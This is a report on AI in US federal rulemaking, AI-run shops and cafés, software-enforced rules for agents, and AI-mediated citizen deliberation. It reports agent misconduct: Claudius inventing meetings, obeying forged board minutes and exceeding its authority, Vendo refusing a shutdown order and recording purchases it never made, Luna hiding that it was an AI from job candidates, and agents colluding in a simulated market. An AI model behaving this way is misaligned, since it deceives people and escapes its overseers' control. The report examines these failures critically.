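The instructions to HUD staff made deletion "the default case". Staff had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet only if they disagreed with a deletion. The law, however, requires an agency to justify a repeal. A busy official would find it easiest to let the recommendation stand, and the file would then contain no human reason for it.

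DOGE also claimed that SweetREX would cut the review of more than 100,000 comments from about 36 hours to 2.4. The 36 hours are hard to believe as a description of current practice:

36 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 100,000 comments ≈ 1.3 seconds per comment

A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that even urgent rules often took weeks at this stage. The claimed saving of over 90% is therefore calculated from a baseline that does not match this employee's account.

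It is unclear whether any of this led to a repeal. One person familiar with the records told FedScoop that the records do not show whether HUD had written or rescinded a rule on SweetREX's recommendation, and that the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would not show it either. HUD's inventory of its AI systems does not list the tool. Democracy Forward sued HUD and three other agencies for more records. In their answer of 30 January 2026 (*Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, 2026), the agencies denied every allegation they did not specifically admit.

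According to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, the Department of Veterans Affairs released records confirming that it had used AI to repeal guidance documents. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the paperwork (*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). A 2026 House bill would have the White House budget office use AI to review all federal rules every year and let each agency decide what to do about the results (FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review*).

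Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* makes a reasonable case for such a review, arguing that AI is well suited to finding rules that duplicate others or depart from statute in a body of text too large for staff to read. But the foundation, which supports deregulation, also expects that a court could strike down a final rule over even minor errors.

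### The plan to draft transport rules with Gemini

In late January 2026 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. According to one attendee, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues, "We want good enough." He wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first version.

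In the demonstration, the presenter typed in a topic from the audience and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, the only part that would be legally binding. The presenter was not very worried about invented facts, since staff would proofread the drafts. He also dismissed most preamble text as "word salad", one employee recalled. Courts look to the preamble for the agency's reasons, so careless text there can lead a court to strike down the whole rule.

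A staff member said the department had by then used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two of the administration's technology officials were sceptical of the department's claim to lead the government in this use of AI, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

Agencies have since reported more modest uses. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation uses agentic AI to categorise public comments and detect their tone. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. At the EPA, AI adoption is "much more aspirational than real", according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026).

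Outsiders cannot tell whether drafting has gone further. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rules and that readers may not detect AI-written text (abstract in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Someone who wants to challenge a rule because AI wrote it would first need to know that it did.

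### Caputo's proposal for a fourth settlement

Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, traces the problem to 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. New technology brings problems that only experts can handle, but courts, Congress and voters then struggle to follow what the experts do. He calls this the capability-accountability trap. He describes three settlements that American law has reached in response: the railway commissions, the 1946 Act after the Depression, and, in the age of complex science, courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges who could not assess the substance of a decision checked the procedure instead. Over time the procedures multiplied and also became hard to follow.

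Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent rulings as an attempt to make government simple enough to understand. In 2024 the Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, and in June 2026 it ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo agrees that accountability has eroded, but he thinks the Court's remedy sacrifices expertise the country needs. His proposal would keep complex agencies and use AI to make them easier to understand. For example, AI could explain a proposed rule in plain language with references to the record, help a layperson frame an objection the agency must answer, or show congressional staff which assumptions a cost estimate depends on.

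How much of the work AI should do depends on the decision. Caputo thinks it could do the most in cases such as disability claims, where an agency applies fairly definite criteria to many thousands of individual cases. Setting an air quality standard is harder, because the agency has to weigh uncertain science and predict how companies will respond. AI could organise that evidence and make the experts' judgment easier to check, but it could not remove the uncertainty. He would not let AI decide how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, or how to balance privacy against security.

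People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about questions of value, so greater accuracy cannot settle them. In a democracy, those who lose have reason to accept the result because they had a say in it and can try to reverse it at the next election. A model's choice gives them no such reason. If an agency presents that choice as a technical finding, which Caputo calls "values laundering", the public may not notice that there was something to vote on. AI should instead show the options and who would gain or lose from each.

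The difficulty is that one rule can contain all of these decisions. Suppose a safety rule costs $300 million now and prevents $1 billion of harm in 30 years. To compare the two, the agency discounts the future benefit at a yearly rate. In millions of dollars, the benefit is worth

1,000 ÷ 1.03³⁰ ≈ 412 at a rate of 3%

1,000 ÷ 1.07³⁰ ≈ 131 at a rate of 7%

so the rule is worth its cost at 3% and not at 7%. The rate largely expresses how much today's public should give up for people 30 years from now. A model that fills in 7% while drafting the analysis has rejected the rule without anyone debating that. Caputo would require the agency to state such assumptions and how it handled the trade-offs, but somebody still has to find them in a draft of several hundred pages.

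His legal proposals start with a larger record, which would include a "Model and System Dossier." The dossier would describe what an AI system does, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how it fails, whether a person reviews its output, who is responsible for it, and every change made to it. If an update substantially altered the results, such as the share of disability claims approved, the agency would have to give notice and explain the effect, because it would in practice have changed its rule.

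Courts would then practise what Caputo calls deference to audit. If an agency had produced the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors verify this, judges would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Otherwise, they would review the decision more sceptically. Openness about its use of AI would help an agency in court, whereas today it mainly gives the agency's opponents something to attack. Challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed.

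The cost of oversight depends on whether audits can be reused. If one audit of a comment-sorting system could serve fifty rulemakings, oversight would grow more slowly than the work it covers. Caputo concedes that his proposal would fail if every rulemaking needed its own audit, since the dossier would then only add paperwork. Suppliers may also withhold necessary information. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that federal purchasing rules for commercial products are unfit for obtaining what agencies and courts need to know about a model's training.

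### Sorting 10,000 comments

Suppose the proposal on longer freight trains attracts 10,000 comments, of which 8,200 are copies of a few form letters and 1,800 are individually written. In 14 of the individual comments, rural fire services warn that a longer train would block the only crossing in town for 20 minutes and keep the ambulance from getting across. Most of these 14 comments begin by saying how much the fire service values the railway.

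A tool that labels each comment as for, against or neutral might count all 14 as support. A tool that sorts comments by topic might group them with several hundred complaints about traffic delays. The official making the decision would then see a summary that mentions some complaints about waiting times.

As with the benefit agent that met its 97% target, high overall accuracy could hide the problem. A tool that files 98% of comments correctly misfiles 200, which could easily include all 14. Random checks may miss them as well. If staff reread 200 of the 10,000 comments, the chance that they see even one from a fire service is

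1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 25%

If they set the form letters aside first and reread 200 of the remaining 1,800, it rises to

1 − (1,600 ÷ 1,800)¹⁴ ≈ 81%

for the same amount of reading. For a court to see that the agency considered the objection, the record would need to contain:

- all 10,000 comments in the original, with the tool's label for each and a list of those it merged as copies or could not place;
- the instructions staff gave the tool, the version of the model, and test results that report errors on rare topics separately;
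- the names of the people who checked the sorting, with what they reread and corrected;
- a dated note showing that the decision-maker received the fire services' objection before making the choice;
- the agency's answer to it in the preamble, with the evidence.

A judge could then trace one fire chief's letter to the agency's answer. The agency may reject the objection, perhaps because railways can split a train at such crossings, but its answer has to address ambulances and not only traffic delays. Caputo's dossier would supply the second item and some of the third. It describes the system in general, so the path of a particular objection has to come from the file on the rule. Agencies usually keep internal drafts and advice out of the record that courts see, and they might try to keep out the tool's labels and the dated note too.

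The instructions officials give an AI tool can do more damage than the tool's sorting errors. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities counted as diversity programmes. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Walter, a civil rights policy lawyer, that officials could just as easily tell a tool to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. A judge who saw only the resulting summary could not tell that the tool had ignored those comments.

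### Reasons written after the choice

An official can make a decision first and have a model write the reasons for it afterwards. The head of the agency might decide to raise the train limit as a favour to a railway, then have a model write a preamble that cites safety studies and answers every objection. The court would then be reviewing reasons that played no part in the decision. Lauren McFerran, who heads a technology institute at the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, told the panel covered by Government Executive that a court needs to see whether the agency really engaged in reasonable decision-making. If the model made part of the decision, its stated reasons may also differ from what produced its output.

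Long before language models existed, government lawyers wrote preambles for choices their superiors had already made, and they still do. Dooling, quoted on Legal Theory Blog, observes that the public usually can't tell whether outside interests supplied the wording. Caputo adds that the duty to give true reasons has always had limited effect because nobody can observe an official's thoughts.

That reply is only partly convincing. Defending a bad choice used to take months of work by engineers, economists and lawyers, any of whom might find that the evidence did not support it and say so. When a model writes the defence in 20 minutes, they lose most of those chances to object.

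Caputo's better answer is to rely less on explanations. Auditors can check whether the cited evidence exists, and can test claims about what drove a decision by looking at how the system behaves in similar cases. This suits disability claims, where an auditor can change one fact in a file and run it again, but nobody can rerun an agency head's decision about freight trains. For rules, it would help more to require the official to sign and date a statement of the choice and its reasons before anyone asks a model for a preamble. The statement could be false, but a named person would have made it, and emails or calendars might show that it was false.

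None of this helps a challenger who doesn't know AI was involved. Courts presume that officials do their work properly. Dooling argues that this presumption was easier to accept when people could assume agencies wrote their own rules. She thinks AI can legitimately assist with rulemaking but people should make the policy decisions. Skerry (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. A complete ban would also stop fairly harmless work such as grouping identical letters, which contractors once did with photocopies and scissors.

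### Mass-produced comments

Caputo warns that AI-generated comments are already flooding rulemakings. Form letters are easy to spot because their wording matches, but a language model can write 50,000 comments that make the same point in different words, as if each came from a different person.

The 50,000 comments should not matter much legally, since they all make the same argument in different words and a sorting tool can group them by content. But they would reduce the 14 fire services' share of the comments from 0.14% to about 0.02%, and staff would have to check any invented facts or studies. An agency head who liked the argument could also cite the total as proof of public support.

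Caputo suggests confirming that each comment comes from a real person and flagging near-duplicates from a single source. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants agencies to have the authority to disregard comments that bots submit fraudulently. Filtering out comments just because AI wrote them would be a mistake, because detection is unreliable and a fire chief may well use a chatbot to express a good objection clearly. Identity checks may also deter some people, such as a railway employee who wants to report a safety problem without giving a name, though an agency could verify names without publishing them.

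These measures work against fake commenters, but not against a trade association that gets 20,000 real members to send comments a model wrote, which is legal and not very different from a letter-writing campaign. The agency would still need people who know enough about railways to recognise the one objection that matters. According to ProPublica, the Department of Transportation had by early 2026 lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

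## Experiments with organisations staffed by AI agents

An agency that loses experienced staff could in principle give their posts to AI agents, with one agent supervising the others. The closest observed cases are small shops run by AI agents. Running a shop requires an agent to spend money, follow its instructions for weeks and deal with people who want something from it, as does much of the work in a public office.

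### Project Vend with one agent in charge

In spring 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic instructed the agent, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that staff called Claudius, to make a profit. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, whose staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. Andon's staff also acted as the shop's wholesalers, but the agent was not told this.

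Claudius quickly found suppliers of unusual goods and refused orders for sensitive items, but the shop lost money. When one employee offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which had started as an employee's joke and which Claudius priced below cost.

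Customers also persuaded Claudius to give discounts. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius acknowledged the problem and announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Nothing in the set-up enforced the plan, and within days Claudius was offering the codes again.

From 31 March to 1 April, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee. It also promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. An office therefore can't use an agent's own notes as its record of decisions.

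### A manager agent and written procedures

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. It still could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on this phase, shows that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

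One of the most effective changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Anthropic wrote that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

The company also added two agents. One designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, and it did fairly well, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. The other, named Seymour Cash, was the chief executive, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. In one message it put revenue at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

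After the AI manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite its manager. The manager and the agent it managed ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. On some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

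Shared weaknesses reduce the value of a second check. Suppose a forged document fools each of two agents one time in five. If their errors are independent, both accept it in

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of cases. If the same forgeries fool both, the figure stays at 20%, and the second agent adds nothing.

### False claims of authority

During the second phase, Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the manager agent. One of them, Mihir, proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague then claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted this. After the colleague suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had become chief executive. The people running the experiment had to return the post to the agent they had chosen. A ballot with one vote per staff account would have caught the invented votes. Claudius also confused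 a vote on a name with an election to the post, and preventing that would have required a rule about who could appoint a manager.

Claudius also exceeded its authority. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Another employee objected that Claudius had no power to hire anyone, and it replied that the manager would have to approve the offer anyway.

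Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested a Claudius machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, who stocked it, wrote the first-hand account that To Vima republished. The first version used the older Sonnet 3.7. After one reporter sent more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last one day. Then a colleague accused it of breaking a company rule he had invented about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut all prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

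The second version had Sonnet 4.5 and the manager agent, and for a while it refused such requests. The reporter who had sent the 140 messages then produced a document that purported to prove the business existed to spread fun among the newspaper's staff. With it came forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the manager's approval powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to the manager, which discussed it with Claudius and gave in, and everything was free again. In Stern's account, the false claims about rules and powers did more damage than the Soviet role-play, though Il Sole 24 Ore later summed up the trial as a kind of socialist revolution.

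Anthropic and Andon told Stern that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because long conversations had filled its working memory, and that this model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude. Neither more memory nor more safeguards would fully solve the problem. Claudius had tools for stock, customers and payments, but Anthropic describes none for checking who may give an order. Valid and false orders both reached Claudius as chat text, so a false order could be better written than a valid one.

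Ignoring every unexpected message would not have worked either. At one point both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. They cancelled it after a member of staff told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. This warning looked much like the journalist's invented rule, but the agents could have checked it in the statute book. To check the journalist's rule, they needed confirmation from someone at the newspaper with the power to set rules. Agents in a public office would likewise have to reject forged orders and obey real ones, unlike Australia's Department of Human Services, which kept averaging incomes after tribunal members had held the practice unlawful.

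When agents deal with one another, each also has to rely on the other's account of what its human has authorised. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded on behalf of staff. One offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its human had allowed it to buy itself a present for under $5. The other agent could not verify this from the message. Estonia's plan for digital mandates would address this problem by letting an office look up what a person had authorised.

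### Two shops and a conference in 2026

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said the office machine did so well after six months that it became a bit boring (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His account is hard to reconcile with the newsroom machine's bankruptcy at about the same time, or with Anthropic's statement in December that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

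In the same article, Lichtenberg describes a test before a business conference in June 2026. About 25 journalists at Fortune magazine asked an agent called Vendo to buy items for the guests, and tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. This is a better result than the newsroom's, though Vendo may have rejected the forged request because of what the journalist wanted to buy, without recognising the forgery.

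Vendo did worse when it had dozens of requests to handle at once, far fewer than the number of files a benefits office has open on any day. It lost track of several orders and recorded that it had bought items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut down and hand control to a person. That was arguably correct if the journalist had no right to stop it, but refusing an authorised official would be a serious failure. Whoever is responsible for an agent should be able to switch it off without its agreement.

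Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the store's agent, Luna, as in effect its chief executive. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Luna also controls opening hours and supplier contracts and chose the two employees. The same article puts spending in the opening month at about $13,000. Early revenue was only about $2,000. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon's launch post, reports that Luna did not tell some candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them.

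Luna told Sherwood News that the shop's success or failure "is on me". On the shop's page, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it approves orders and schedule changes without asking anyone and could technically fire staff. But Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the two workers on guaranteed pay, so the company bears the losses. Luna can explain its decisions but has nothing to lose by them, so Andon is still the accountable actor in Bovens's sense.

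A café in Stockholm followed in mid-April. An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, ran it while people made the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had sold goods for more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of the errors. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Lichtenberg. Petersson concedes that agents do better in simpler businesses, and estimates that they are about two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care.

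### Rules outside the agents

Project Vend's designers corrected many faults by rewriting the agents' instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is enough for agents that can gain from breaking the rules. They propose placing rules and penalties in software the agents do not control. They draw on the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who distinguish norms, which state what someone must or must not do, from rules, which also state the consequence of not complying. A prompt that only forbids an agent to fix prices is a norm, because it states no consequence.

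Their mechanism works in six steps:

1. Before the agents start, the designers issue a manifest, a public, machine-readable document that lists the rules, the penalties and the ways back to good standing.
2. The agents act, and leave public data such as the quantities they sell.
3. A monitoring program, the Oracle, compares the data with the manifest's rules and opens a case if it finds signs of a violation.
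4. A procedure written into the manifest selects the consequence, depending on the agent's current standing.
5. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest allows this consequence, imposes it and adds it to a log that permits no later changes.
6. The agents receive a notice of their standing and of how to improve it.

Pierucci and colleagues define a governance graph as a map of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In the version they tested, an agent moves from active to warned, fined and finally suspended. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined agent can earn credits through good behaviour that reduce its next fine. An auditor can read the graph without access to the models, and it stays the same size however many agents there are.

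Such a system would have limited the damage from the forged board minutes. If the shop's checkout had refused any price below cost until a named person at Andon unlocked it, the journalists would have had to pay at least cost price even after persuading both agents. However, somebody must be able to change the manifest, and an attacker could deceive or bribe that person instead. In Albania, the agency whose leaders are under investigation would have this power.

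### Stated and enforced rules in a simulated market

*Institutional AI*, the companion paper by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), tests the mechanism on collusion. Two agents run rival firms that make the same two products. In each round they choose how much of each to produce, and each product's price falls as its total output rises. The agents do not communicate, but they see the results of up to 30 past rounds. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), agents in this position divided the market, with each firm taking over one product.

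A simplified example shows why that pays. Suppose each unit costs $40 to make, and the price in dollars is 100 minus half the number of units on sale. If both firms compete in both products, each makes 40 units of each. The price is then $60, and each firm earns

2 × 40 × ($60 − $40) = $1,600 per round

If each firm makes only one product, its best choice is 60 units. The price rises to $70, and the firm earns

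60 × ($70 − $40) = $1,800 per round

Buyers pay $10 more per unit, and each firm gains $200. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that collusion stops paying when

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its expected size and Δπ is the gain from colluding. With a gain of $200 and a one-in-four chance of a penalty, the penalty has to be at least $800. The lowest fine in their experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or $630 here, which would be enough if the firm expected to pay it in about one round in three.

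The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned collusion, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, the Oracle watched the market and the Controller imposed penalties. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs used the same model for both agents, and three combined different models. Each of the six pairs played 15 times under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

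| Result | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban had little effect on average, but its effect varied by model. With two Grok agents the mean score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while with two GPT-5 Mini agents it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairs. It required many interventions, including 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one such action.

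The contrast is striking, but the design favours enforcement in some ways. The researchers tuned the penalties in trial runs, whereas the ban was one fixed text. Agents in the third condition also received a notice every round, and the comparison does not separate the effect of these reminders from that of the fines. The score is based on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is, which are also among the signals the Oracle penalised, so the agents might have learned to avoid those signals and kept prices high in another way. Total profits fell by about 16%, but the fines may account for part of that, so the fall does not show how much buyers gained. The experiment also did not test what happens when someone lies to the agents about who is in charge.

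### From a shop to a public office

Some of these findings should apply to public bodies with little change. Checking a price before quoting it resembles checking a register before refusing a claim, and both are easier to enforce in software than in a prompt. For example, a payment system could hold every debt notice until it contains a calculation for each fortnight. This kind of enforcement suits requirements that a program can verify, such as a consultation or signature, but an Oracle would have much more trouble detecting that an agent had misjudged hardship.

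The penalties transfer less well to a public office. A fine can influence an agent whose goal is profit, but an agent that handles housing benefit has no profit to lose. Its office could instead withdraw permissions, so that the agent again needs an official's approval for actions it had been taking alone. But restricting an agent can disrupt the service. When the Controller suspends one firm, its rival can still supply the market, whereas claims pile up if an office suspends its only agent and has no officials left who can do the work.

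A shop also has no coercive power. Claudius sold cola for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, so its bad pricing hurt only the shop. A benefit claimant can't go to a different office, and the one she deals with can take money out of her tax refund. Most of Claudius's mistakes cost its owner money and showed up in the accounts within weeks, whereas Robodebt's mistakes appeared in the accounts as savings.

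Even an agent's generosity would do harm in a public office. The journalist who sent 140 messages got free snacks for everybody. A claimant with the same patience and skill might persuade an agent to make a payment the law does not allow, while someone with an equal or better case who never writes back gets nothing.

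## AI in citizen deliberation

Governments also use AI to find out what citizens want, before there is any case to decide. In deliberation, people exchange reasons on a public question and reconsider their views before taking a position. A citizens' assembly does this with a few dozen or a few hundred randomly selected residents, but it is expensive, takes weeks and needs trained facilitators. AI could let thousands of people take part, or help a small group agree sooner. Success is harder to measure than in a benefits office, because there is no correct answer to compare the result with.

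### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind. Its system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system works like a mediator who sees each party in private and then proposes a text they might all accept. The participants never talk to one another.

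A group usually has five members. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, give the number of candidate statements at each stage. With those numbers, a round on a question such as lowering the voting age to 16 runs as follows:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
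3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four statements.
5. The participants rank the four statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the participants rank again.
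7. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The vote uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. A round takes about 15 minutes. The Habermas Machine follows a fixed sequence, so it is not an AI agent. Its predictions only narrow down the candidate statements, and participants can correct a bad prediction when they vote.

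### What the experiments found

The study included 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. This is a modest lead over amateurs and does not show how the system would compare with a professional. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

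The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other. A group split three to two scores 20 percentage points, and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points after the sessions. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. Agreement did not rise in a control experiment where participants only read and rated each other's opinions. Groups also moved closer together in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the private mediation may matter more than the AI.

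The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the UK. Agreement rose again, and on some questions most groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that normally come before the discussion. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants. It also does not check facts, so a group with a shared misconception could easily agree on a statement that repeats it.

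The main criticism since then is that the experiments' high ratings cannot show whether participants worked through their differences or the model found wording bland enough for everyone to accept (Flechtner 2026, *The Deliberative Deficit*). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from Volpe, that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory because Habermas did not make consensus the goal of discussion.

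Several of the system's designers answer part of this criticism in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They define common ground as propositions that people accept for the sake of the conversation, without necessarily believing them. A statement of such propositions could clarify what remains in dispute before a vote or negotiation. The defence is good if officials use the statement to prepare a decision, but weaker if they present it as what the public wants.

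Later technical studies have relied on simulated participants. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran a version of the procedure with a small Google model and measured how well the statement fitted the participant it suited least. Generating 50 candidate statements instead of one did not clearly improve that fit.

### Polis in Taiwan and Kentucky

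Public bodies have more experience with Polis, an open-source platform. Participants post short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's, but cannot reply. The software uses statistics rather than a language model to group people who vote alike and look for statements that every group supports.

Polis became famous through its use in Taiwan. In 2015 vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic technology volunteers ran with the government, used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Uber's supporters and opponents both wanted insured passengers and properly licensed drivers, and the government drew on these points in its 2016 rules for app-based taxis, although it was not bound to do so.

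A recent example with a language model is from Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County, which expect rapid population growth by 2050. Bong Somoy's *A Kentucky Town Experimented with AI*, a Bengali news report, says that in 2025 the county asked residents what they wanted for their community over the next 25 years. In 33 days, nearly 8,000 people contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on Polis, anonymously and in several languages. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, said that a normal town hall meeting on such topics drew 23 people.

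An AI tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then sorted the ideas into topics and wrote up where people agreed and disagreed. It identified 2,370 ideas with at least 80% agreement, including more medical specialists, new uses for empty shops and more restaurants on the north side of town. In a survey by Jigsaw, local leaders estimated that the tool had saved an average of 28 working days.

The 80% needs some care. A million votes on 4,000 ideas come to

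1,000,000 ÷ 4,000 = 250 votes per idea

on average, or about 3% of the participants. Agreement was also free, because nobody had to choose between a specialist clinic and a lower tax bill. When about 60% of all ideas pass the threshold, the county has learned a good deal about what people like but not much about what to do first.

Volunteers began turning the ideas into recommendations for the county's leaders. It is hard to find a decision that changed as a result. HelloNation (2026) emphasises the breadth of participation in a promotional release about the city's nomination for a civic award. Google is extending the method. According to PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026), local governments can use it at no operational cost, and similar projects are under way in Chattanooga, Riverside and the Canadian city of Kitchener.

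A consultation report listing residents' shared wishes cannot by itself change who decides, but an election did so in a separate dispute in Bowling Green. In June 2026 the city commission twice rejected a six-month pause on data centres, by three votes to two, and adopted strict zoning rules instead. Cathy Severns, a local activist, said residents had only asked for time to learn about the subject (WKU Public Radio, *Data center concerns give grassroots organizing new focus in southcentral Kentucky*, 2026). Commissioner Melinda Hill replied that she had listened to residents and professionals and chosen the best option. In November voters removed her and elected Tom Morris, who had campaigned for the pause (WKU Public Radio, *Data center concerns sparked major wins for local candidates*, 2026).

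### Delegates that speak for individual citizens

Even on Polis, people have to find time to read and vote. Some researchers therefore propose AI delegates, agents that learn a person's views and take part on their behalf. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a delegate that negotiates with other people's delegates and returns to its owner with a proposal, or with questions when it is unsure about something important. Forethought considers it an unsolved problem how to make a delegate serve its owner's real interests rather than please the owner in the short term.

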